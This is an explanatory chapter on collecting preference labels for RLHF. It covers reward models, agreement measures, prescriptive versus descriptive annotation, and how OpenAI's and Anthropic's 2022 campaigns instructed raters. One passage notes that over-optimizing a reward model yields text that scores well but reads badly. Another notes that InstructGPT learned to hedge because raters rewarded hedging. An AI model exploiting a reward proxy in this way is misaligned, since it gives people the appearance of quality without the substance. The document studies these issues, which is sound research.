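# Prescriptive and Descriptive Annotation of Subjective Preference Data

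## Preference labels, reward models and measures of agreement

In preference annotation, people compare a language model's responses and record which one is better. These people are called raters, annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. Developers of chat assistants pay for the records, called preference labels, because the labels can be used to steer a model's training. Before annotation starts, someone has to decide what "better" means and whether raters should apply the developer's written standard or use their own judgment.

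The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is attractive because it works for goals nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful reply or a good poem (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Most people can say which of two replies or poems they prefer, and they find that far easier than writing a good one themselves. The version that later work treated as standard came from OpenAI. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, trained versions of GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstrations and comparisons, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured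 the InstructGPT models at about the same rate as those who had.

### From one choice to a trained assistant

In February 2025, Lambert asked two commercial models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One model wrote rhymed couplets about a fish with an ocean in her heart. The other wrote a looser poem that plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. A rater might read both and prefer the one about memory.

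Annotators often record their choices on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; some early projects used eight points, which forces a choice because there is no midpoint. Most developers then discard the grades and train only on the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Meta proposed using the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. Some set-ups keep ties. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning simulated environments from preferences, codes a tie as 0.5, halfway between a win for one side and a win for the other.

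In this bare form, the label does not record the rater's reason. She may have liked the joke about memory, disliked couplets, or found the ocean too sweet, and the label would be the same. The chosen response is not necessarily correct either. Lambert points out that all the responses shown may be wrong, and one will still be better than the others.

Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. They feed it the chosen and the rejected poem and adjust its parameters so that the chosen one tends to score higher. To get more out of each rater's time, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses at once (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs) for about 33,000 prompts. Once trained, a reward model can score goldfish poems that no rater has read and replies to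 prompts that no rater has seen, so people don't have to judge every response the assistant produces in training.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score only approximates what people want, and optimizing for it too strongly can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what role raters' judgments are supposed to play in this training, and notes that almost all of his analysis applies to such variants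 because they too train on human preference data.

Raters' habits can pass through the reward model into the final language model. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and went through the possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may therefore have tended to favour responses that hedged, and the reward model learned this pattern.

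### The Bradley-Terry formula

Turning choices into scores takes a rule that connects the two. The standard one dates from 1952, when the statisticians Bradley and Terry published a paper on the method of paired comparisons in the journal *Biometrika*. Write rA and rB for the scores of responses A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. Developers fit a reward model by finding the parameters that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of -log P(chosen preferred to rejected). A pair contributes a loss of about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen poem two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen poem two points below. Confident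 wrong predictions therefore have the largest effect on the parameters during training.

Using the formula means assuming that each response to a given prompt has one underlying strength, a position on a single line from worse to better. It also means assuming that raters' choices reflect that strength with noise, so they sometimes choose the weaker response, and do so more often the closer the two are in strength. Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them.

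The formula also implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, it predicts that they will prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Actual preferences may not follow this rule. Someone might prefer A to B for its wit, B to C for its accuracy and C to A because it is short, and no set of scores can represent that cycle. Lambert lists such failures among the ways measured preferences depart from theory, though he still calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

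The score depends only on the prompt and the response, with no term for the rater. Suppose 70 per cent of recorded choices favour the memory poem. Every rater might mildly prefer it and choose it about 70 per cent of the time, or seven in ten raters might love it while the rest strongly dislike it. Both cases produce the same gap in scores, so nobody can tell from the reward model's output which one is true.

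### Subjective tasks and checkable ones

Lambert compares choosing between the goldfish poems with answering who is president of the United States. Unlike the choice between poems, the question about the president has a right answer that anyone can look up, so a rater who picks a different answer is mistaken.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call a task subjective when there are "diverse valid beliefs" about what the correct labels should be. Their main example is hate speech. People disagree widely about which posts are hateful, and although some views are more common than others, none is objectively true.

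The word "valid" in this definition means that several of the competing answers must be defensible. Disagreement alone does not make a task subjective, because people can disagree about a hard arithmetic problem that has only one answer. Subjectivity is also a matter of degree. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers agree more at the extremes of a hate scale than in the middle, so a highly subjective task can contain items that hardly anyone disputes. Even a mostly objective task, such as tagging words by part of speech, leaves some room for judgment.

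Many of the questions developers ask about an assistant's responses are subjective. Helpfulness is at least partly subjective, since Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted, and two careful readers can infer different things from the same prompt. They had more trouble with harmfulness, and dropped a question about whether an output was potentially harmful because it required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. Style may be the clearest case. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for fiction, contrasts mathematics and programming, where solutions are objectively verifiable, with writing, which has no standardized solutions.

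Training practice now follows the same distinction. For mathematics, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer replaces a rater's preference. They use preference labels mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify, so they need raters most where there is no answer key to check the raters' labels against. Language models now supply some of these labels too, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data for the latest assistants is unknown.

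### Measuring agreement

Developers have no answer key for preference labels, so they often check raters against one another. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two raters. It was 72.6 per cent among the InstructGPT raters who produced the training data, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. Their reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as raters matched each other. In an experiment that split the raters into five groups, the models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6 per cent of those made by raters in the group held out of training.

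Raw percentages overstate agreement, though, because some matches happen by chance. Two people who tick boxes without reading will match some of the time, and often if both favour the same box. If two raters each mark four posts in five as harmless at random, they will agree on "harmless" 64 per cent of the time and on "harmful" 4 per cent of the time, giving 68 per cent agreement without any judgment.

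Kappa is a statistic that takes this out:

kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often raters use each label. The numerator is therefore the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most possible beyond chance. Full agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

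Röttger and colleagues had one group of 20 people mark 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. On average two members of the group agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, which sounds respectable. Kappa was 0.20. Working backwards from those two numbers, expected agreement must have been about 67 per cent, the level that arises when raters use one of the two labels roughly four times in five. In round figures:

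kappa = (0.74 - 0.67) / (1 - 0.67) = 0.07 / 0.33 ≈ 0.21

The raters had covered about a fifth of the distance from chance to full agreement.

The InstructGPT raters had almost the same raw agreement, 72.6 per cent. If the two responses are shown in random order and ties are ignored, two raters who guess will agree half the time. On these assumptions, 72.6 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, more than twice the value for the Twitter posts. This is a rough estimate from a published percentage, but it shows that raw agreement percentages from different labelling tasks are not directly comparable.

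Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used, compares more than two. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With the figures above, that is 1 - 0.26 / 0.33, again about 0.21. Alpha works even when each rater has labelled only some of the items. It can also give small disagreements less weight than large ones, which suits graded preference scales, where "A is slightly better" is closer to "A is much better" than to "B is much better".

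These corrections have a weakness when one label is very rare, because expected agreement is then so high that little room remains above it. If 95 per cent of labels are "harmless", chance gives 90.5 per cent agreement, and raters who match 93 per cent of the time have a kappa of only 0.26. A low value may reflect a lopsided set of items as much as it reflects the raters.

Agreement often cannot be computed. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater because of cost, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labels could have helped them find the items on which their contractors disagreed.

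When an item has several labels, agreement statistics measure how much raters disagree, but not why. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the data (an ambiguous sentence, missing context), the task (vague instructions, an awkward interface) and the raters, who have different values and backgrounds and are sometimes careless. They also cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that individual annotators labelled the same items inconsistently around 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. So some of the disagreement between two raters would presumably appear even if one person had labelled the items twice.

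Röttger and colleagues distinguish two annotation paradigms that treat disagreement between raters differently. In the prescriptive paradigm, raters apply one written standard and set their own opinions aside, so a disagreement points to an error by a rater or a fault in the standard. In the descriptive paradigm, raters give their own judgments, and their disagreements are part of what the developer set out to collect.

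## The two paradigms: what raters are told and what the labels mean

The words "descriptive" and "prescriptive" come from older fields. Descriptive linguists study how people use language, while prescriptive grammarians set rules for how they should use it. Ethics has a similar split between studying the moral judgments people make and working out how they should act. Röttger, Vidgen, Hovy and Pierrehumbert applied the two terms to data labelling in a paper released in 2021 and published in 2022. They consider neither paradigm better in itself, and they advise anyone commissioning labels to decide in advance what the labels are for and write the raters' instructions to suit.

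### One pair of responses, two instruction sheets

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a note to an upstairs neighbour who practises the drums at midnight. Response A sarcastically congratulates the neighbour on his upcoming world tour. Response B politely asks him to stop playing by ten.

A developer gives a rater this instruction: "Choose the note that is less likely to give offence. Sarcasm aimed at a real person counts as offensive, even if you find it funny." The rater laughs at note A but chooses B. A month later, another developer shows her the same pair with a different instruction: "Which note do you like better? We want your own opinion, so don't guess what other people would choose." She chooses A.

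Her two labels contradict each other, but each is correct under the instructions she was given. B was the right choice under the written standard. When the developer wanted her own opinion, she would have been wrong to choose B instead of A because it seemed the respectable answer.

A second rater, who dislikes sarcasm, chooses B both times. The two raters agree under the written standard but disagree when asked for their own taste, although the raters and the notes are the same in both cases. Someone who had the labels but not the instructions could not tell whether the disagreement was a fault.

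### What a label estimates

In the prescriptive paradigm, every rater tries to give s(x), the correct label for item x under the written standard. Extra raters are useful because they catch mistakes. If each rater applies the standard correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three will be right about 97% of the time.

In the descriptive paradigm, a label records v_i(x), person i's view of item x, so one label is evidence about one person. With labels from a well-sampled group of people, the developer can estimate how a population divides. Suppose 60 per cent of users would prefer the sarcastic note. A majority vote of five randomly chosen users will favour the polite one about 32 per cent of the time, and whichever note wins, the result doesn't show the size of the minority. With a hundred users, the developer could estimate the share to within about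 ten percentage points.

This is why Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of each item requires dozens, if not hundreds, of raters. Few projects can pay for that many. One project they mention collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

### What each paradigm is good for

A content moderation engineer at a social media company needs prescriptive labels, because the model must apply the company's policy regardless of what the engineer or the raters think of it. The policy can be long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Disagreement between raters helps the developer find labels to correct or guidelines to clarify. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the chosen view and object to it, but only if the developer publishes them.

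Writing the guidelines is hard because the writer has to know the subject and the data, choose which view to encode, and foresee new cases. Raters then need training and enough time to look things up. Even so, their personal views affect the labels. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not remove it.

Descriptive labels can show researchers what different people find hateful, and show developers how many users would accept a model's decision. Studies using such labels have found that non-Black raters are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate randomly chosen social media comments as toxic. Across eight countries, views on the harm done by sexually explicit language varied strongly, but people in all eight saw support for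 mass murder as very harmful. Developers can also train on descriptive labels, either by modelling each rater separately or by teaching a model to predict the distribution of labels.

The difficulties of descriptive annotation resemble those of a survey. The developer has to decide whom the raters should represent and then find enough of them. Because no right answer is specified, a divided vote may reflect either sincere differences or carelessness. Standard training methods are also designed for a single answer per item, and reducing the labels to a majority vote discards the differences that the developer paid to collect.

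The paradigm also affects recruitment, though researchers differ on how much. In *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Bhandari (2023) considers a planned dataset of hate against sexual minorities. He argues that if the raters have a precise codebook, the developer can employ people with no connection to the targeted group, but if the definition of hate is partly up to the raters, it helps to recruit people with an insider's perspective. Röttger and colleagues would recruit a diverse group in both cases, because guidelines always have gaps and raters fill them with their own judgment. Their advice seems safer, since a developer rarely knows where the gaps are before labelling begins.

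### The experiment with 200 Twitter posts

The 20 people who labelled Twitter posts as hateful or not, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.20, were one of three groups in an experiment on how much instructions matter. Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 UK workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned ten men and ten women to each group. All 60 labelled the same 200 posts in the same order.

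The researchers picked posts that were likely to divide people. The posts came from an existing dataset in which three raters had labelled most items, and the researchers took only posts on which those raters had split two to one. The majority had called half of the posts hateful and half not hateful. The three new groups received different prompts:

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
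|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Disregard your own feelings and apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members as such | 72.5% | 0.15 |

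Raters agreed far more when given detailed guidelines than when asked for their own opinions (p < 0.001). The difference was especially large for posts that had divided an earlier set of raters.

The control group may be the most useful part of the experiment for people who write instructions. These raters had a question about criteria and a definition that sounds precise, but they agreed with each other no more than raters who said how they felt. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. A developer who defines "harmful" in one sentence may therefore think raters are applying her policy when they are mostly giving their own opinions.

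Röttger and colleagues told the prescriptive group to disregard their personal feelings, but left that instruction out of the control group's prompt. The gap of 21 percentage points between these groups could therefore come partly from that instruction. The guidelines are the more likely cause, since setting one's feelings aside does not help anyone decide what counts as "abusive". Separating the two effects would have required a fourth group that received the instruction but not the guidelines.

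Agreement also doesn't guarantee correct labels. If the guidelines had defined a hateful post as one containing an exclamation mark, the raters would have agreed almost perfectly, but the labels would have been useless for finding hate. Twenty people can misread a sensible rule in the same way, too. The experiment measured how often raters matched one another, not how often they reached the verdict the guideline writers intended.

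Given the prescriptive group's published agreement and kappa, its raters must have used one of the two labels for roughly 83 per cent of their judgments. The earlier majority votes had split the same posts evenly, so at least about a third of the group's labels must contradict those votes. This doesn't make the group's labels wrong, because the earlier raters had worked from their own brief definition, but the group's 94 per cent agreement can't show which set of labels is better.

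### From hate speech to preference data

The raters in this experiment at least knew that the question was about hate, but someone comparing two responses from an assistant may first have to decide which qualities count. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, extended the two paradigms to cover this choice. In political theory, an empty signifier is a word with no fixed meaning, which different groups fill with their own. They argue that "alignment" is such a word, and that almost everyone can support it as long as nobody says what it involves.

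They separate the choice of qualities, which they call dimensions, from how those qualities are defined. A developer can ask about a broad dimension, such as which response is better, or a specific one, such as which is more honest. Definitions can be prescriptive or descriptive, as before. The two sheets for the drummer's note differed in both dimension and definition. "Less likely to give offence" is specific and came with a definition, while "like better" is broad and came without one. "Which note do you find funnier?" would be specific but still descriptive.

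Kirk and colleagues sort published projects into the four resulting combinations:

- **Broad and prescriptive.** For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers at OpenAI asked raters which summary was best, but also described at length what makes a summary good, including its coherence, purpose and style.

- **Specific and prescriptive.** Google's raters for LaMDA, a dialogue model, judged named qualities such as safety and informativeness. Google supplied detailed definitions and based the one for safety on its own AI principles.

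- **Broad and descriptive.** A public website let visitors compare answers from two chat models and choose the better one, call a tie or reject both. It gave no account of what "better" meant.

- **Specific and descriptive.** In a project that set people to provoke bad behaviour from models, Anthropic asked them which response was more harmful and deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

The broad option lets a developer find out about qualities she hadn't thought of, but she learns less about why people chose as they did, and raters may take shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer. Definitions also matter more for some qualities than for others. Kirk and colleagues quote a 1745 Polish dictionary whose entire entry for "horse" is that everyone can see what a horse is. Raters can judge a response's length in much the same way, but not its harmlessness.

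The boundaries between the two paradigms are loose, as Kirk and colleagues admit. They cite Google's guidelines for LaMDA as a prescriptive example, but those guidelines also told raters to use their common sense. The framework is more useful as a set of decisions for a developer to make and write down than for classifying finished datasets.

### Two documented campaigns from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant data are old for this field, but their developers described what they told raters in unusual detail. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

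OpenAI took a largely prescriptive approach. Candidate raters labelled examples that the researchers had already labelled, and Ouyang and colleagues looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own answers, both on flagging sensitive text and on ranking responses. They also scored the candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. Once work had started, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and also named the raters and OpenAI's customers as influences.

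The instruction sheet for the final evaluations defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples and includes rules for trading them off. For borderline cases, however, raters are to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and the sheet ends with an instruction to use their best judgment. The campaign was prescriptive, but it used something close to a descriptive question for cases its rules did not settle.

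OpenAI also changed its standard between training and testing. When raters labelled data to train the reward model, they had to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, because that was what the researchers "really care about". A more helpful response could still win, but only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law. Under these instructions, a response that fully answered a dangerous request could win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the evaluation.

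Anthropic left much more to its raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to test training techniques rather than define helpfulness and harmlessness, so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret these qualities "as they see fit". In conversations about ordinary tasks, the workers chose the more helpful and honest response. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful response.

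Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality and variety of their writing, without checking whether the workers agreed with them. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. They did impose one rule, which was that lying isn't helpful and workers should reward only responses that were also honest. The rule had limited effect because the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking and workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

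Bai and colleagues found only about 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and called this poor by comparison with similar work. The figure for OpenAI's training raters was 72.6 per cent. These figures can't establish that looser instructions caused the gap of almost ten points.

OpenAI measured agreement among raters, whereas Anthropic measured agreement between raters and researchers. Anthropic's crowdworkers could have agreed well with each other and still matched the researchers only 63 per cent of the time if they largely shared an idea of helpfulness that the researchers didn't hold. Anthropic's figure is also based on only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect that these were a poor sample, because their preference model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

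The campaigns also treated close calls differently. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, whereas OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality and dropped them when training the reward model. Each company also used its own models and prompts, and some pairs of responses are harder to judge than others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 per cent on the easiest, a larger difference than the gap in agreement between the two companies. When the researchers discussed the comparisons among themselves, agreement reached about 95 per cent.

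Even within OpenAI's campaign, stricter selection of raters did not go with higher agreement. Ouyang and colleagues chose the raters who produced training data partly for their agreement with the researchers. The raters who produced no training data did not take the screening test, but they agreed with each other more often, 77.3 per cent of the time.

### The unmanaged middle ground

Röttger and colleagues warn mainly about datasets whose makers never chose between the paradigms. They argue that the labels in these datasets neither show an interpretable range of views nor follow one view consistently.

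Suppose a developer asks ten raters which of the two notes to the drummer is "more appropriate", without further instructions, and seven choose the polite one. Some may have chosen the note they preferred, and others may have guessed what the company would allow. The developer can't treat the labels as applications of a policy, because she gave the raters none, or as a survey of their views, because some may not have been reporting their own. Hiring another hundred raters would only give her a more precise measurement of the same mixture.

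Röttger and colleagues say that most of the field has worked like this. But in their own review of 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse, they judged five to be very aligned with one paradigm, four to be moderately aligned, and only two to belong clearly to neither. One of those two had 11 detailed criteria, but one was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves each rater to decide what is problematic. The other was the source of the 200 posts in their experiment. The review was selective, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that the makers of these datasets rarely stated their intentions. Even for the three most descriptive datasets, Röttger and colleagues had to infer the aim from the questions put to raters.

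Kirk and colleagues found similar confusion in preference data. In an early paper on training models from human preferences, researchers described judging summaries as subjective, but on the same page considered averaging several labels to reduce the "noise". Anthropic's 2022 data is somewhat ambiguous too. Workers used their own judgment, as in a survey, but Kirk and colleagues point out that the dataset does not account for who the workers were. Bai and colleagues also treated agreement with researchers as a sign of quality, which makes most sense if the researchers' view was the standard. The ambiguity did them little harm because they were testing a training method, but it matters more to someone who reuses the data as a record of what people want.

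Annotation campaigns can fall between the two paradigms. OpenAI's instructions left the cases they didn't cover to raters' judgment, Anthropic's included a rule about lying, and Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can discourage personal views without eliminating them. Gaps in a written standard are manageable as long as someone is responsible for filling them. OpenAI's raters could ask the researchers about edge cases, and the researchers could answer and amend the instructions. In an unmanaged dataset, nobody has decided whether a disagreement needs an answer.

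A developer also can't easily choose between the paradigms after collecting labels. Bhandari gives the example of a company that wants to filter only explicitly hateful comments. Raters who used their own idea of hate would mark implicit hate as well, so their labels would be the wrong training data. A majority vote would only give the company the most popular idea of hate among its raters, and the company would still need people to relabel the comments under its own rule.

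## Applying a written standard: how rules become labels

To apply a written standard, a rater reads the case, finds the rule that governs it, decides whether the facts fit the rule's terms, and gives a verdict. Suppose a developer's guidelines include the rule "A response must not mock a private individual." A user asks for a comic speech for her brother's fortieth birthday, and the assistant writes one about his terrible cooking. One rater marks the speech as a violation, and another passes it.

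In the prescriptive paradigm, the developer has to find out why the raters disagreed. If the second rater missed the rule or mistook the brother for a celebrity, the developer corrects the label. If both raters read the rule carefully and still differ over whether affectionate teasing counts as mockery, the guidelines have a gap, and nobody can say which rater is right until the developer decides and amends the rule. She also has to relabel any earlier cases that the new wording affects.

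### Vague terms, conflicting rules and unforeseen cases

"Mock" is fairly clear compared with some words developers have used. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare written principles for AI models with laws and find principles as vague as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile". Even "minimize harm" leaves a reader to decide whether harm includes hurt feelings or a damaged reputation, and the same reader may decide differently from one case to the next.

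Clear rules can still conflict. If the guidelines also require the assistant to adopt the tone a user asks for, an assistant asked for a rude birthday speech can't follow both rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts in OpenAI's model spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but risky information is also restricted. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, a model may break one of these rules whether it answers or refuses.

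Other gaps appear only when a case arises that the writer hadn't imagined, such as a brother who asks the assistant to mock him. The Thai bar examination's official grading regulation, for example, ranks essays by whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is, but doesn't specify how to grade an essay that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers to three questions. Two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 to the answers to one question that had this omission, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

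Agreement among the examiners (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions and -0.34 on the five answers to this one. Fifteen answers is a very small sample, and one strict examiner caused the split. But all three had written questions and model answers for this exam, so lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the disagreement. They applied the regulation in much the same way and differed on how to handle the case it didn't cover.

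A standard may also settle whether a response is acceptable but not which of two acceptable responses is better. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user in danger who asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and the AI graders that checked the responses against the spec passed them all. A rater choosing between these responses would probably prefer the helpful refusal, but she would rely on her own view of what helps.

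Writing more rules would close some of these gaps, but broad wording is also useful. He and colleagues note that it helps legislators agree on a text and lets a law adapt to circumstances they didn't foresee. Legal systems can use broad wording because courts settle what it means. Courts follow earlier rulings, give some laws priority over others, and can strike down a law too vague to guide anyone. An annotation project can copy this on a small scale by ranking its rules and keeping a log of decided cases for raters to follow.

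### Recording the rule as well as the verdict

A developer can't tell from a verdict alone which rule the rater applied, or whether she consulted the rules at all. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose a guideline-centred method in which raters record the rule instead. The rater sees the guidelines but not the classes they lead to, and selects the guidelines that fit the item. The researchers then look up each guideline's class in a table. If another project uses the same guidelines but different classes, its researchers can change the table and reuse the raters' selections.

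Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on sentences from news articles, which raters classified as subjective or objective. Five of the 12 guidelines described subjective sentences and seven described objective ones. Two raters assigned classes in the usual way, and two others selected guidelines. Each pair worked through the same 200 sentences in two batches. In the second batch, alpha for the classes was 0.62 for the pair using the usual method and 0.58 for the pair selecting guidelines. Alpha for the choice of guidelines was only 0.39.

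The two raters who recorded guidelines selected different sets of them for 115 of the 200 sentences. In 66 of these cases, both sets led to the same class. The sets had no guidelines in common in 58 of the 66, and in the other eight, one rater selected all of the other's guidelines plus at least one more. The pair therefore agreed on the class of 151 sentences but selected the same guidelines for only 85, a gap that would not be visible from the classes alone.

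Some of those hidden disagreements may be harmless, since a sentence can be subjective for two reasons at once. They start to matter when the developer amends one of the guidelines or a new sentence fits only one guideline. When the raters discussed all 115 cases, they settled 72 by adopting one person's selection and 15 by combining the two. In 25 cases they agreed on a selection that neither had made at first.

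Meanwhile, the raters using the usual method said that they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on, and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guidelines well enough to stop looking at them, or they may have drifted away from them. The guideline-centred method can distinguish these possibilities, which labels alone can't, but it took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences instead of 60. With only two raters per method, the study can't separate the effects of the method from differences between people. A developer might still find the extra time worthwhile for training raters and for checking a sample of their work.

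### When tighter guidelines raise agreement

Most projects record only the labels and judge their guidelines by how well raters agree. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how agreement changes as guidelines develop. Pastor and Oostdijk wanted to label whether tweets about COVID-19 and immigration contained enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone who says she won't get a COVID vaccine because she wants to have children one day leaves out the claim that the vaccine causes infertility.

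Three students helped develop the guidelines by labelling four sets of about 40 tweets each and discussing each set afterwards. On the first set, their agreement was barely better than chance, with an alpha of 0.018. For the second, the students also had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion and identify the pattern of reasoning that connected them. Before the third, the researchers defined more precisely which unstated claims counted as politically controversial, and added a list of subtopics and examples. Alpha on that set reached 0.454.

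The two changes probably affected the labels differently. Writing out an argument makes it harder to label a tweet on a vague impression, so this step probably improved the students' judgments. Defining the subject matter changed the question they were answering. Under the looser guidelines, a student could count an unstated claim about politics in general, but the tighter ones excluded it. The labels became more consistent, but they now described a narrower category, so they were better only for someone who wanted that category, as Pastor and Oostdijk did. The students had also had more practice by then and were reading different tweets, so the guidelines may not account for the whole rise in consistency.

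Alpha fell to 0.310 on the fourth set, although two of the students agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.746). But one of those two had produced runs of poor annotations throughout the work, especially towards the end of sets. The researchers attribute these runs to a loss of attention or mental overload, and they left this student out of the final campaign.

That campaign used five annotators and guidelines that stayed fixed after a trial batch. Even so, alpha for the full set of labels ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches of about 185 tweets. One team of three annotated the batches with the highest agreement and another annotated those with the lowest, so Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that agreement depended mainly on who did the annotating. Alpha therefore reflects the annotators as well as the guidelines, and a developer can raise it either by rewriting the rules or by hiring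 annotators who think alike.

Annotators who agreed on a label did not always agree on the reason. One tweet accused officials of using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. Two annotators found an enthymeme in it, but one reconstructed an argument about the false data and the other an argument about political control.

Pastor and Oostdijk warn against maximising agreement in tasks like this, because the variation may be useful. When they trained a model on estimated probabilities instead of majority labels, the share of enthymemes it found in a test set rose from 61 to 71 per cent. The evidence for this benefit is thin, because the test set had only about 50 enthymemes, so the gain was roughly five tweets, and because they changed the training objective at the same time.

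### Fact labels and verdict labels

Even with a fixed rule, labels can depend on which part of the rule the developer asks about. She can ask for a verdict label by asking whether the birthday speech breaks the rule against mockery. Or she can ask for fact labels, on whether the speech names a private individual and makes jokes at his expense, and work out the verdict herself. If the rule depends only on those facts, both methods should give the same result.

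Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. The researchers invented rules for four settings, based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. An item broke the rule if it had any one of three features:

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Average gap between the two kinds of label |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
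| Meal | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Pet | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 points |
| Comment | Negative about race, religion or other sensitive traits; threatening; obscene | About 10 points |

For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited people through Mechanical Turk. For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule gave fact labels, saying whether each of three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person marked any of the three. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each group whose answers counted as a violation.

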